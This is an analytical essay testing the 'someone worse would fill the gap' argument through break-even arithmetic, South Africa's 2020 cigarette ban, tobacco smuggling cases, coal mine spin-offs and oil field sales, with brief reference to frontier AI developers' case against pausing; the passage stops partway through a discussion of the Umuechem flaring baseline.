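# The argument that a less careful actor would fill the gap, from tobacco and oil to frontier AI

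## What the argument claims and how it could be tested

People use the replacement argument to defend continuing something harmful or dangerous. They say that stopping would do no good, or would do harm, because a less careful actor would do the same thing instead. Tobacco companies and coal producers have used it against bans and refusals. Companies that build the most capable AI systems now use it to explain why they will not stop on their own, even as they warn that such systems could cause catastrophes. The argument is mostly a factual claim about what others would do and how much damage they would cause, so evidence can count for or against it.

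In British American Tobacco's press release *What would a world with no legal tobacco industry really look like?* (2013), Kingsley Wheaton, the company's head of corporate and regulatory affairs, warned that without legal tobacco firms "traffickers would fill the vacuum". Waratah Coal argued in court that its proposed mine in Queensland, Australia, would make no difference to total emissions because its coal would displace lower-quality coal that emits more. The Land Court of Queensland's *Waratah Coal Pty Ltd v Youth Verdict Ltd & Ors (No 6)* (2022) sets out that argument and the judge's reasons for rejecting it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents the AI version in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its published rules on the safeguards it will have in place as its models grow more capable. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without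 strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Wheaton had in mind the end of an entire legal industry, Waratah the loss of one mine, and Anthropic a pause by one company among several. The size of the withdrawal matters, because a market can usually make up for one mine more easily than for all of them. Otherwise the reasoning is much the same, and it contains four claims that can be true or false separately:

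- Others would fill the gap. The replacement rate is the share of the withdrawn activity that they supply, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).
- They would be worse. This is the comparison premise: the replacement would do more harm per unit of activity than the actor who withdraws.
- The speaker's presence does not make the whole activity bigger or faster. Any amount by which it does, instead of displacing someone else, is the entry effect.
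- Staying brings benefits that leaving would lose, such as influence on the rules that everyone must follow.

Speakers often add irrelevant losses to that last claim. British American Tobacco's list of losses included its £171m of research spending in 2012, about $200 billion a year in tobacco taxes worldwide, and its employees' jobs. But the taxes and jobs would also disappear if every smoker quit and nobody trafficked cigarettes, so they are reasons to want a cigarette industry and don't show who would replace it. Anthropic's claim that pausing would leave a developer unable to do safety research is more relevant, because that research might reduce the harm from other developers' systems.

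### The break-even rate

Suppose an actor withdraws one unit of activity, say a tonne of coal. That saves the harm the unit did, *h*. Others then supply *r* units in its place, where *r* is the replacement rate, and each of those does harm *h′*. Total harm changes by

*r* × *h′* − *h*

Withdrawal makes things worse only if this is above zero, which happens when *r* is greater than *h*/*h′*, the break-even rate. Others must fill more than half the gap if the replacement is twice as harmful, and more than about 91% of it (1 divided by 1.1) if the replacement is only 10% more harmful. The right-hand column below shows what happens when others fill 80% of the gap, as a percentage of the harm the withdrawing actor used to do.

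| Replacement's harm per unit | Break-even rate | Change in total harm at 80% replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 100% | −20% |
| 10% more | 91% | −12% |
| 50% more | 67% | +20% |
| Twice as much | 50% | +60% |

The argument therefore holds only if others would replace enough of the lost supply, and be enough worse, to increase the total harm. As Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison said that coal from other countries produces 50% higher emissions than Australian coal. AAP FactCheck's *Does foreign coal produce 50 per cent more emissions than Australia's?* reports that his office gave no source when asked. On his figure, other producers would have to replace more than two thirds of any lost Australian coal before emissions rose. In Waratah's case, the Land Court of Queensland found that the mine would most likely displace coal of similar quality and emissions. That puts the break-even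 rate close to 1, so even complete replacement would leave total emissions about the same.

Below the break-even rate, withdrawal does some good even when others fill most of the gap. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours made this point about individual jobs in 2015, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*: if half of the harm you appear to do would have happened anyway, the other half may still be a great deal.

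The two remaining claims can be added to the same calculation. Let *b* be the harm that the actor prevents elsewhere by staying, and *e* the activity by others that exists only because the actor is there, both per unit of the actor's own activity. The extra activity might come from rivals it provoked, or from investors who came in after it showed that there was money to make. If withdrawal would undo all of that extra activity, the break-even rate becomes (*h* − *b*)/*h′* + *e*. With a replacement that is 10% worse, the break-even rate falls from 91% to about 73% if staying prevents harm equal to a fifth of the harm the actor does. If staying prevents no harm elsewhere, but each unit of the actor's activity leads rivals to add a fifth of a unit, the rate rises to about 111%. Withdrawal would then reduce harm at every possible replacement rate, because others cannot replace more than 100%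 of the activity withdrawn.

The entry effect is often hard to reverse, though, because a company's exit doesn't remove the rivals its entry drew in. *e* may be large when a firm is deciding whether to start, but close to zero ten years later when the same firm is deciding whether to stop. A firm can therefore have had a bad reason for entering an industry and still have a good one for staying.

The arithmetic works better for coal and cigarettes, which have easily defined units, than for AI. Anthropic worries about how fast AI develops and who leads, and the harm it fears is a catastrophe that may never happen. One can still read *h* and *h′* as risks, but then the replacement rate has to be given for a particular date. If a rival would build the same system three years later, the replacement rate is zero until then and 100% once the rival has built it. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends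 on what people would do with it.

### The chain of replacement

The comparison so far, between the actor who leaves and the one who steps in, is too simple, for a reason that first came up in discussions of which jobs an ethical person should take. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) calls the view that your effect in a job is the difference between what you do in it and what your replacement would have done the Simple Analysis. This view leaves out the Iteration Effect, in which your replacement would have come from another job, someone else would have filled that one, and so on. Todd's alternative, the Sophisticated Analysis, counts each step of the chain.

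The same thing happens with firms. If a careful firm, A, takes one of two contracts and does 10 units of harm where a less careful firm, B, would have done 12, A seems to have prevented 2. But B still has its staff and money, and it takes the other contract, doing 12 units of harm where a third firm, C, would have done 9. The two contracts produce 22 units of harm with A in the business and 21 without it (12 from B and 9 from C), even though A is more careful than B, the firm it displaced.

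Now suppose C does not exist. Without A, B takes one contract, nobody takes the other, and the total harm is 12. With A, the total is 22, because A adds all of its own harm and displaces none of anyone else's. The result depends on where the chain of displacement stops. If opportunities are scarce and many firms can take them, a newcomer pushes another firm out of the business. If capable firms or skilled people are scarce, the less careful rival takes another opportunity, and the newcomer's contribution is an entry effect.

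This is one reason the people who had promoted the idea of replaceability came to rely on it less. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* had applied it to harmful industries, using the example of someone who goes into banking to give the salary away. By 2015 Todd was giving the idea less weight, partly because a skilled job that one person turns down often stays empty for lack of a suitable substitute. 80,000 Hours also pointed out that the person you displace can work elsewhere. That is good when the job is at a charity, because another organisation gains a useful worker, but in a harmful trade it may lead to one more harmful firm.

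### What evidence bears on each part

Bans and exits are the natural place to look for the replacement rate, because they show what happens to the total once a supplier has gone. For a sales ban, the replacement rate compares illicit sales after the ban with the legal sales that disappeared. Tobacco Reporter's *BAT* (2020) reports that in July 2020, during South Africa's temporary ban on cigarette sales, British American Tobacco's local company declared that illicit suppliers now controlled the entire market. Illicit suppliers have the whole market under any complete sales ban, whether people are smoking nearly as much as before or hardly at all, so their market share does not measure replacement. Counting buyers has a similar flaw. Imperial Brands, another cigarette maker, told the British Parliament that 93% of South African smokers bought tobacco despite the ban, but a smoker who goes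 from twenty cigarettes a day to five still counts as a buyer.

It also matters whether the buyer or the seller withdraws. China's ban on Australian coal between 2020 and 2023 did not reduce the amount of coal it burned, and China instead bought more from Indonesia, Russia and Mongolia and mined more at home, according to the UQ Gas & Energy Transition Research Centre's *What lessons can Australia learn from China's coal import bans?* (2026). This is good evidence that a determined buyer can find other sellers quickly. It is weaker evidence about closing a mine, because that removes coal from the market, whereas other countries could still buy the coal that China refused.

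The replacement rate can also change. *Illicit tobacco*, by the British anti-smoking group ASH, reports that the number of illicit cigarettes smoked in the UK has fallen by almost 90% since 2000. Britain did not ban cigarettes in those years, so the figure does not show what would happen after a ban, but it does show that an illegal trade can shrink. A government that can police the replacement can lower the rate, and a forecast leaves this out if it assumes traffickers will supply the market regardless of enforcement.

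The cleanest evidence on the comparison premise comes from sales of working assets. When an oil field or a mine changes hands and keeps producing, the sale itself doesn't change the ground, the equipment or the product. If the harm per barrel or per tonne then changes, the new owner's conduct is a likely cause, provided that one allows for ageing equipment and for sellers who get rid of their worst sites first. Mining has seen many such transfers. IMD's *Coal* describes how Rio Tinto left coal completely in 2018 and how Anglo American put its coal assets into a separate company. However, these transfers provide little evidence about the replacement rate, because a company that sells a mine has arranged for its own replacement, so the buyer's output doesn't prove that closing the mine would have been useless.

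The entry effect is the hardest of the three to measure, because it requires an estimate of how a whole field would have developed without one of its members. The best evidence comes from new entrants. Researchers can check whether an entrant's money and staff came from rivals, which suggests displacement, or from outside the field, which suggests growth. They can also check whether established firms rushed out products or raised their spending in response. This evidence can't give a precise figure for *e*, but it can show whether zero is plausible.

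### The conduct test

Another kind of evidence concerns the speaker. The conduct test is whether an actor behaves as it would if the replacement argument were its real reason for carrying on. A firm that carries on only because a worse actor would take over ought to welcome anything that stops the worse actor too. It would support rules that bind both itself and its rivals, and would say in advance what would make it stop. It would have no reason to seek out customers whom no rival would have served. It would also want to know the replacement rate, since its whole case depends on it.

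A company's support for a rule that binds only its rivals does not test the argument. British American Tobacco UK's *Written Evidence to Tobacco and Vapes Public Bill Committee* (2024) called for more money for border and trading-standards officers and for £10,000 penalties on underage sales, measures that would mainly burden smugglers and shopkeepers. The company opposed a ban on sales to anyone born from 2009 onwards, which would have made it lose customers permanently, arguing that the ban would hand the market to criminals. It did propose a minimum age of 21 as a less restrictive way to achieve the same aim, and that would also have reduced its legal sales somewhat. Anthropic favours outside oversight of all relevant frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, and has adopted some commitments that apply when it can be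 confident that its competitors are doing the same. Those are the right kind of promises for the test, though they require little of Anthropic until the condition is met.

Internal papers reveal more than public positions. The Examination's *British American Tobacco touted anti-smuggling efforts* (2026) reports on two studies by Benoît Gomis and Allen Gallagher of the University of Bath, based on documents a former employee gave their research group. In a memo about Ethiopia from 2013, the year of Wheaton's warning about traffickers, the company was unwilling to reduce the leakage of its own cigarettes into illegal trade because it could not yet replace them with legal ones, and a competitor or an illicit trader would have filled the gap. This is the replacement argument again, but the feared result is lost sales instead of the harm to society in the public version. The company did not answer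 The Examination's questions, but has previously said that it "emphatically rejects mischaracterisation" of its work against illicit trade. Gomis and Gallagher belong to a group that studies tobacco control, and the papers cover only one region up to about 2014, so they do not settle the company's motives everywhere.

A clear failure of the conduct test would show that the argument was not the speaker's real reason, but the argument could still be true. British American Tobacco's *Fighting the black market* calls illegal cigarettes a threat to the company's business and a danger to the public, and both can be true. In January 2023 its South African company, explaining planned job cuts, said that 70% of the country's tobacco trade was illegal. Bhekisisa, a South African health news outlet, traced the figure to a misquoted study that the company had paid for, and gave 54% as the independent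 estimate. The company had exaggerated in its own interest, but even by the independent estimate more than half of the trade was illegal.

Sincerity doesn't guarantee that the argument is right either. The comparison premise requires people to judge whether they are more careful than a competitor they know mostly from outside. That judgment is seldom tested, because nobody replaces them as long as they stay. If two companies each sincerely believe that the other is more dangerous, at least one of them is wrong.

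## Cigarettes under South Africa's 2020 sales ban

South Africa banned cigarette sales for almost five months, from 27 March to 17 August 2020, as part of its Covid-19 lockdown. Botswana and India also banned tobacco sales during their lockdowns, but for only 12 and 6 weeks (Filby, van der Zee and van Walbeek, 2021, *The temporary ban on tobacco sales in South Africa*). Because every legal seller had to stop at the same time, the South African ban is a rare test of the tobacco industry's claim that smugglers will supply whatever legal firms cannot.

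### What the companies said

The industry warns that smugglers pay no tax, don't check buyers' ages and ignore the rules on cigarette contents and packaging. British American Tobacco South Africa, which says it has 78% of the country's legal market, made this case throughout the ban. On 6 May it dropped a threatened lawsuit in favour of talks with the government, as Engineering News' *SA's largest cigarette company drops proposed legal action against tobacco ban* reports. By the end of the month it was going to court. It argued that the ban would drive millions of smokers to the illicit market, undercut tobacco regulation and encourage crime, and that it was costing the Treasury 35 million rand a day in excise tax, according to TimesLIVE's *Batsa off to court to force removal of ban on sale* (2020). Japan Tobacco, which makes Camel and Winston, supported the case, BloombergQuint's *BAT Appeals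 to Court After South Africa Digs In on Tobacco Ban* reports.

The government banned cigarette sales because it worried that people would spread the virus by sharing cigarettes, and that smokers would become more seriously ill and fill the hospitals. It gave smokers two days' warning. The lockdown was supposed to last three weeks. On 23 April the president said that cigarette sales would resume on 1 May, but the government reversed that decision a few days later.

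### How many people stopped smoking

Most of the evidence comes from the Research Unit on the Economics of Excisable Products at the University of Cape Town, which favours tobacco control and has no links to the industry. Its first online survey ran from 29 April to 11 May and produced 12,204 usable responses. Van Walbeek, Filby and van der Zee estimated in their report on the survey, *Lighting Up the Illicit Market*, that 41% of smokers had tried to quit and 39% of those had succeeded, so about 16% of all smokers had quit. Around 90% of those who still smoked had bought cigarettes during the ban, and the average price had risen by 90%.

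The second survey, from 4 to 19 June, had 23,631 usable responses. Filby and colleagues found that about 9% of these smokers had quit, and that 93% of those who hadn't quit had bought cigarettes despite the ban. The average price of a cigarette had risen by nearly 250% from its level before the lockdown, from 1.63 to 5.69 rand. More than 70% of the quitters had stopped in the first six weeks, so extending the ban seems to have persuaded few others to quit.

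The quit rate rose slightly between May and June, from an unweighted 7.4% to 9%. May's 16% is not comparable with June's 9% because it is weighted. The researchers gave more weight to people from groups that were scarce in the sample, so that it would match South Africa's smokers by race, gender and province.

Weighting made so much difference because quit rates varied widely by race. In the second survey, about 39% of African respondents had quit, compared with 2.2% of White respondents. White people made up 57% of that sample but only about 10% of the country's smokers. Weighting the second survey's quit rates by race and gender gives an overall quit rate of about 27%. But the African smokers who filled in the online questionnaire were not typical of African smokers, many of whom are too poor to have much internet access, and giving their answers more weight doesn't fix that. Critics made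 this point in affidavits for British American Tobacco's court case. *Smoking and Quitting Behaviour in Lockdown South Africa* (van Walbeek, Filby and van der Zee, 2020) explains that the researchers accepted the criticism and stopped weighting.

Better data came after the ban, from a broadly representative national telephone survey of 6,130 adults in November and December 2020. The Cape Town unit had sixty seconds of the interview for questions about smoking. Of the 737 people who had smoked before the ban, 7.8% (after weighting) said that they had smoked no cigarettes on a typical day during it. About 55% of those quitters had gone back to smoking by the time of the interview. Among 480 established smokers, who had reported smoking in a 2017 survey, 7% quit during the ban and 71% of the quitters relapsed. That relapse rate is imprecise because it is based on only 40 quitters.

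| Survey | Dates in 2020 | Smokers | Quit during the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| First online survey | 29 April to 11 May | 12,204 | 16% weighted, 7.4% unweighted |
| Second online survey | 4 to 19 June | 23,631 | 9.0% |
| Third online survey | 16 September to early October | 3,766 | 16.7% |
| National telephone survey, all smokers | 2 November to 13 December | 737 | 7.8% |
| National telephone survey, established smokers | 2 November to 13 December | 480 | 7.0% |

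The third online survey went only to people from the second who had agreed to further contact, and quitters may have been more willing to take part. *Back to Normal?* (van Walbeek, van der Zee and Filby, 2020) reports that slightly more than half of the quitters in the third survey had relapsed. Two commercial surveys found far higher quit rates, 44% in a survey by the market-research firm Ask Afrika and 49% in one by the technology company M4JAM. Both firms said their samples were representative, but neither published enough detail to show it.

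The telephone survey is the best guide to how many people quit, but it may have counted some quitters as smokers. Someone who gave up halfway through the ban might have reported their average smoking for the whole period. This probably makes little difference, since most quitting happened in the first few weeks.

### How much of the lost supply came back

Quit rates alone don't give the replacement rate, because people who kept smoking may have smoked less. The telephone survey didn't measure how much people had smoked before the ban, so the estimate has to come from the online surveys. In the June survey, continuing smokers averaged 16.4 cigarettes a day before the lockdown and 13.1 in the month before they answered. The 9% who quit had been light smokers, averaging 7.8 a day, and had smoked only about 4.5% of the sample's cigarettes before the lockdown. Overall, the sample was smoking about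 76% as much as before.

That figure also differs from the replacement rate, because roughly a third of the cigarettes sold in South Africa were already illicit before the ban. If the sample was typical, 67 of every 100 cigarettes its members smoked before the ban were legal and 33 were illicit. During the ban they smoked 76, all of them illicit except for any left over from before. Illicit suppliers had therefore added 43 cigarettes to replace the 67 legal ones, a replacement rate of 64%. If the sample had smoked only legal cigarettes before the ban, the rate would be 76%. The true rate for these smokers is probably somewhere in between, because they mostly bought multinational brands, which were less likely to be illicit.

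The researchers excluded 1,371 answers from people who reported smoking more than one and a half times as much as before, reasoning that many had probably misread the question and given a total for the month. If all of those people had really doubled their smoking, the sample's consumption would have fallen only to about 84% of its old level, and the replacement rate would be between 76% and 84%.

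The range of 64% to 84% applies to the survey respondents, who had smoked about twice as much as the typical South African smoker. Many of them came to the questionnaire through a petition against the ban. Lighter-smoking groups cut down by a larger proportion. African men went from 8.3 cigarettes a day to 5.7, a fall of 31%, while White men, who smoked more, went from 20.4 to 16.2, a fall of 21%. The national replacement rate may therefore have been lower, but the surveys aren't enough to establish that.

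At a replacement rate of 64%, an illicit cigarette would have to do 56% more harm than a legal one before the ban increased total harm. At 84%, it would have to do 19% more. Illicit cigarettes are unlikely to do that much more damage to smokers' lungs and hearts, because most of that damage comes from burning tobacco, which both kinds contain. The industry's case is stronger on other kinds of harm. The government collected no excise on the illicit sales, and dealers made large profits. The ban also seems to have encouraged the sharing it was supposed to prevent, as the proportion of continuing smokers who shared more than half of their cigarettes rose from 1.7% to 8.9%.

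### Who filled the gap

The industry was right that someone would step in. Filby and colleagues identified the manufacturers from the brands people reported, weighting each answer by how much the person smoked.

| Manufacturer | Share before the ban | Share in June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| British American Tobacco | 48.0% | 8.7% |
| Japan Tobacco International | 15.3% | 4.1% |
| Philip Morris International | 11.5% | 4.4% |
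| Gold Leaf Tobacco | 12.2% | 26.3% |
| Carnilinx | 5.5% | 14.3% |
| Best Tobacco | 1.5% | 10.7% |
| Amalgamated Tobacco | 1.9% | 9.6% |
| Pacific Cigarette | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The first three companies in the table are multinationals, and their combined share fell from 75% to 17%. The others are local or regional firms. Since continuing smokers had cut down by a fifth, these shares imply that for every 100 cigarettes they smoked before the ban, the multinationals' sales fell from 75 to about 14, while other manufacturers' sales rose from 25 to about 66. By that measure, other manufacturers replaced two thirds of what the multinationals lost, consistent with the estimate from total consumption.

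The local firms that gained customers during the ban may have been less careful than the multinationals they replaced. In *When Cigarette Sales Suddenly Become Illegal*, van der Zee, Filby and van Walbeek (2022) say that both groups have been accused of illegal activities in South Africa, but that the local firms sold far more cigarettes too cheap for the full tax to have been paid. The local firms deny evading it. They had also built up their business in street stalls and spaza shops, the small informal shops common in townships, which could carry on trading when supermarkets could not. The ban therefore favoured companies whose usual way of selling cigarettes was already hard for the authorities to see. When sales became legal again, the multinationals won back most of their customers, but their share of the sample's purchases was nearly 64% in September, compared with 77% before the ban.

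Many of the cigarettes sold during the ban came from established factories in South Africa, not from gangs who brought them in from abroad. In early May the tax authority found three production lines running at one plant, whose owner said it was producing for export, although exports were still illegal. The government then let manufacturers produce for export while the ban on domestic sales continued. Van Walbeek and colleagues thought companies would probably divert some of those cigarettes to local buyers, who were paying more than three times the old price.

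The multinationals' brands also remained on sale, and by June they accounted for about one cigarette in six. The survey doesn't show whether they came from old stock, imports or cigarettes meant for export, and the companies might have had nothing to do with these sales. But if a manufacturer's own products help fill the gap it warned about, the manufacturer has some control over the replacement rate and can't treat it as fixed.

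### How far the result applies elsewhere

South Africa was a bad place to try a ban. Its illicit cigarette market was already one of the country's best-known policing problems, and enforcement had weakened since 2015 and 2016, when the head of the tax authority closed the special units that investigated it. *Tackling illicit tobacco during COVID-19 pandemic* puts the illicit share of the market before the lockdown at 30–40%, and criticises the government for having no strategy against illicit trade and no control over manufacturers' exports.

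Researchers who want to end tobacco sales permanently usually recommend waiting until fewer than 10% of adults smoke, announcing the date well in advance, and offering medication and counselling. About 20% of South African adults smoked before the ban, and the government added no support for quitting beyond the existing telephone quit lines. For these reasons, Filby and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the case to argue for or against a permanent ban.

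Smokers also expected the ban to end. Van der Zee and colleagues explain the low quit rate partly by an economic theory of addiction, which holds that addicts respond less to a price rise they think is temporary. A smoker might pay triple for a few months but not for the rest of their life. *Exploring a Road Map to Achieving Tobacco Endgame in sub-Saharan Africa* adds that the ban was never meant to end tobacco use, did not prohibit smoking and did not block other sources of supply.

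Most of these conditions would have made replacement easier, so a better-prepared ban might well have a lower replacement rate. But a longer ban could raise the rate. Illicit cigarettes were still expensive in June, and price was the main reason people gave for trying to quit (56% of those who tried, compared with 11% who cited the ban itself). Over several years, smugglers might build larger supply routes and compete until prices fell. Five months is too short to show which effect would be larger.

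Van Walbeek and colleagues argued in July 2020 that, instead of banning sales, the government could have cut smoking about as much by raising the tax on a pack of twenty from 17.40 rand to 50 rand or more. Some smokers would have turned to untaxed cigarettes, but the legal market would have survived and the government would have collected the tax. They recognised that this would work only if the authorities could control the illicit trade, which South Africa had failed to do.

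### One seller leaves: CVS in 2014

The pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in all of its American stores in September 2014, giving up about $2 billion a year in sales. Walgreens and other rivals went on selling cigarettes, as did petrol stations and corner shops, so a CVS customer could usually find the same brand within a few minutes' walk.

Published estimates suggest that some cigarette purchases disappeared after CVS stopped selling tobacco, although one would expect a replacement rate of nearly 100%. *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing* (Polinski et al., 2017) tracked household purchases and found that households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38% more likely to stop buying them than those that bought elsewhere, though most did not stop. An earlier analysis by CVS estimated an additional fall in cigarette sales of about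 1% in states where it had many pharmacies, compared with states where it had none. Polinski and colleagues worked for CVS's parent company, which had publicised its decision heavily and had an interest in showing that it worked.

Even if the true effect was zero, the exit probably did no harm. Another licensed shop sells the same cigarettes with the same taxes and age limits, so the break-even rate is about 100%. The warning about smugglers applies only when legal sellers all leave at once or prices rise sharply, so it is not a reason for a single company to stay in business while others still sell legally.

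### The companies' own part in smuggling

British American Tobacco's campaign against the ban is weak evidence of its motives. The multinationals lost more customers than anyone else, so they would have wanted the ban lifted whether or not they cared about illicit trade. It is harder to explain why the local manufacturers' trade body, the Fair-Trade Independent Tobacco Association, also went to court to end the ban, since its members had gained market share and were selling at several times the old price. The association lost its case. British American Tobacco won its case on the grounds that the ban was unconstitutional, as *A Media Analysis of the COVID-19 Tobacco Sales Ban in South Africa* records, though by then the government had already announced that the ban would end.

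The conduct test is more revealing when applied to what manufacturers did about smuggling before anyone proposed to ban their products. A firm that opposes restrictions because it fears smugglers should keep its own cigarettes away from them and want a tax authority that can catch them. Filby and colleagues say that the multinationals had played a large part in undermining South Africa's tax authority, and that they had lost credibility with policymakers even before the lockdown because this was exposed.

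The clearest legal finding is from Canada. In the early 1990s, when Canadian tobacco taxes were high, manufacturers exported large numbers of untaxed cigarettes to the United States, and smugglers brought them back. The companies meanwhile argued that high taxes caused smuggling, and the government cut the taxes in 1994. In July 2008 two of the manufacturers, Imperial Tobacco Canada (a subsidiary of British American Tobacco) and Rothmans, Benson & Hedges, pleaded guilty to helping people to sell or possess tobacco without the required tax stamps. They paid criminal fines of C$200 million and C$100 million, and their civil settlements brought the total to more than C$1 billion.

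This weakens the companies' argument as well as their reputation. Their forecast that customers would switch from taxed to smuggled cigarettes came true partly because of their own shipments. In the break-even calculation, some of the supply that was supposed to replace theirs was their own, and they could have reduced it by shipping less.

The European Community had accused Philip Morris International and other manufacturers of involvement in smuggling. In July 2004, Philip Morris International settled without admitting guilt. It agreed to pay about $1.25 billion over twelve years, control more carefully whom it supplied, help the authorities trace its cigarettes, and make further payments if they seized large quantities of its genuine products. These terms show that a manufacturer can influence where its cigarettes end up, and they gave Philip Morris International a financial reason to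 try.

Smugglers supplied most of South Africa's smokers in 2020. But the manufacturers' past conduct is a good reason to distrust their forecasts, and to ask how much of the smuggling expected under any future ban would depend on cigarettes from their own factories.

### After the ban, and the comparison with Australia

The ban's worst effects may have come after it ended. Legal cigarette sales in South Africa were 48% lower in the 2020–21 financial year than in the year before, and still 42% lower in 2021–22, when there was no ban. The fall in the number of smokers explains only a small part of this. If five months without legal sales led smokers to buy illicit cigarettes for years afterwards, the calculation for June 2020 leaves out a large part of the harm.

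British American Tobacco now blames the ban for the end of its manufacturing in the country. In January 2026 it announced that it would close its Heidelberg factory, which was running at 35% of capacity, by the end of the year. Bizcommunity's *BAT South Africa's 50-year legacy ends as illicit market forces factory closure* quotes the company's estimate that about 75% of the market is illicit, but the company has exaggerated in the past. Le Roux (2026), in *British American Tobacco stubs Heidelberg plant as illicit smokes snuff 230 jobs*, says that independent data broadly support the estimate, but the figures cited come from the Transnational Alliance to Combat Illicit Trade, a business group, and measure lost tax rather than market share.

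It is also unclear how much of the decline is due to the ban. The multinationals had been losing customers to cheaper local firms since 2010, and the illicit share had already risen to about 30% by 2017, after the tax authority's investigators lost their jobs. The ban accelerated this change. The company also blames tax increases, and it is staying in the market and plans to import the cigarettes it sells there.

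In Australia, illicit cigarette sales have grown without a ban. Years of steep tax rises have made its legal cigarettes some of the most expensive in the world, and many smokers now buy untaxed ones. Tobacco companies paid for the most widely quoted estimates of this trade, first from KPMG and later from FTI Consulting. The Australian Taxation Office also estimates the trade as part of its work on unpaid duty, and for years its estimates were well below the industry's.

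Even an accurate estimate of the illicit share would not show that the taxes had failed. If legal sales fell from 90 cigarettes to 40 while illicit sales rose from 10 to 40, the illicit share would rise from 10% to 50%, but people would be smoking a fifth less.

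## Oil fields sold to less careful owners

The sale of an oil field can test only the comparison premise, that the replacement would be less careful, because the seller hands the whole site to a buyer who intends to keep producing. South Africa's ban, by contrast, tested whether others would supply what legal firms had stopped selling.

The buyer may produce more or less oil than the seller did. A field that pumps twice as much oil will usually burn off more gas even if its owner is just as careful, so a rise in the total gas burned doesn't by itself show that the buyer does more harm per barrel.

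### The case for keeping a coal mine

Glencore, a Swiss mining and trading company, became the best-known defender of keeping coal mines. Ivan Glasenberg, its chief executive until 2021, argued that selling them would pass the problem to someone else without reducing total emissions. Glencore promised to keep its mines, let production fall as they ran out, and close them. In June 2021, Anglo American instead moved its South African mines for thermal coal, the kind that power stations burn, into a new company called Thungela and gave the shares to its own shareholders.

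At first, therefore, the same people owned the same mines, and the only change was that Anglo American's accounts looked cleaner. But Anglo American had been getting out of thermal coal, whereas Thungela had no other business, and in 2023 Thungela bought control of another mine, Ensham in Queensland. That fits Glencore's warning. However, a tonne of the same coal emits the same carbon dioxide whoever mines it, so keeping a mine helps the climate only if the owner mines less, or stops sooner, than a buyer would have.

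Glencore has closed some older mines, but it also bought out its partners in the Cerrejón mine in Colombia, and in 2024 it bought most of the steelmaking-coal business of Teck, a Canadian company. Glencore could also defend these purchases as keeping the mines from worse owners, but that reasoning would justify buying every coal mine that came up for sale. When it decided in August 2024 not to spin off its coal business, it said shareholders wanted to keep the business mainly for the cash it generates.

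### About 3,000 oil and gas deals

In the oil industry, critics of the sellers make this argument more often than owners do. *Transferred Emissions*, a 2022 report by Malek, Baxter and colleagues for the American group Environmental Defense Fund, quotes Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, warning that moving carbon-intensive assets from public to private companies would not get the world to net zero.

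Malek and colleagues examined 2,995 deals in which oil and gas production assets changed hands between 2017 and 2021. They checked whether each buyer and seller had any of four climate commitments. One was a promise to end routine flaring, which is burning off the gas that comes up with oil during normal production, not just in emergencies. Another was membership of the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership, whose members agree to base their methane reports on direct measurement.

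| Commitment | Deals moving assets away from owners with it | Deals moving assets towards owners with it | Value of deals moving assets away |
|---|---|---|---|
| End routine flaring | 298 | 119 | $144.9 billion |
| Methane target | 211 | 88 | $115.6 billion |
| Net-zero target | 155 | 71 | $86.4 billion |
| Methane Partnership member | 150 | 79 | $76.8 billion |

One deal can appear in several rows. Roughly twice as many deals moved assets away from a committed owner as towards one. Most deals did neither, because they were between companies without commitments. Even for flaring, only about 10% of all deals moved assets away from a committed owner.

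The study measures each company's commitments as they stood in early 2022, even for a deal made in 2017, because Malek and colleagues wanted to know who looks after each asset now. Some sellers may therefore have had no commitment at the time of the sale.

Malek and colleagues followed three sales to see what the buyers did. They chose the sales partly for the quality of the data and did not present them as typical. The Environmental Defense Fund described "dramatic emissions increases" after such deals in its press release, *As Oil Majors Take on Climate Goals*, but only one of the three cases shows a measured increase.

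In the first case, Apache sold more than 2,000 wells in West Texas to Slant Operating, a small company backed by private equity, in July 2021. About 40% of the wells were inactive, and inactive wells can leak methane until someone plugs them. Apache had been plugging 169 wells a year in the region. If it had kept the wells and continued at that pace, it would have needed about 14 years to plug all its inactive wells there. Slant, at its ten-year average pace, would need more than 120 years to plug the 859 inactive wells it bought. But Apache chose which wells to sell, and an unusually large share of them were inactive.

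The second case is evidence against the comparison premise, at least for that field. Oasis Petroleum sold its wells in the Delaware Basin in Texas to Percussion Petroleum in March 2021. In the six months before the sale, Oasis flared 11.7% of its gas there, compared with 4% for similar producers and 1.5% for the basin as a whole. Percussion flared about as much as Oasis had, while the average for the basin fell by 38%. Both companies were poor operators by local standards. Oasis might have improved along with its neighbours if it had kept the wells, though nothing in its record there suggests that it would have.

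### The Umuechem field

The third case made the news. In January 2021 Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold their share of oil mining lease (OML) 17, a block in the Niger Delta that includes the Umuechem field. The buyer was Trans-Niger Oil & Gas, part of the Nigerian group Heirs Holdings, whose company Heirs Energies runs the block. Shell's local company reported a payment of $533 million, and Shell was among the lenders who financed the purchase, according to Energy Voice.

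Capterio, a company that tracks flares by satellite, found almost no routine flaring at Umuechem between 2013 and the sale. Afterwards the field flared about 4.1 million cubic feet of gas a week. Press accounts have put the increase at fourfold, ninefold and more than 700%. These multiples mean little because the starting figure is close to zero, so a slightly different baseline can double them. The volume is a more useful measure, at about 6 million cubic metres a year, or less than 0.1% of the 6.6 billion that Nigeria flared in 2025 according to World Bank figures in allAfrica's *NNPC, Oando Join Global Push to End Gas Flaring* (2026).

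The baseline is also open to doubt. *Oil Companies Violate Nigerian Laws, Flare Gas, Face No Sanctions* (2026), in the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times, describes flares that have lit the sky over Umuechem for decades. Malek and colleagues themselves mention local campaigns against flaring near the field since the early 2000s. These accounts are compatible with Capterio's baseline if the older flares went out before 2013 or burned at a neighbouring site, but otherwise the baseline is too low.

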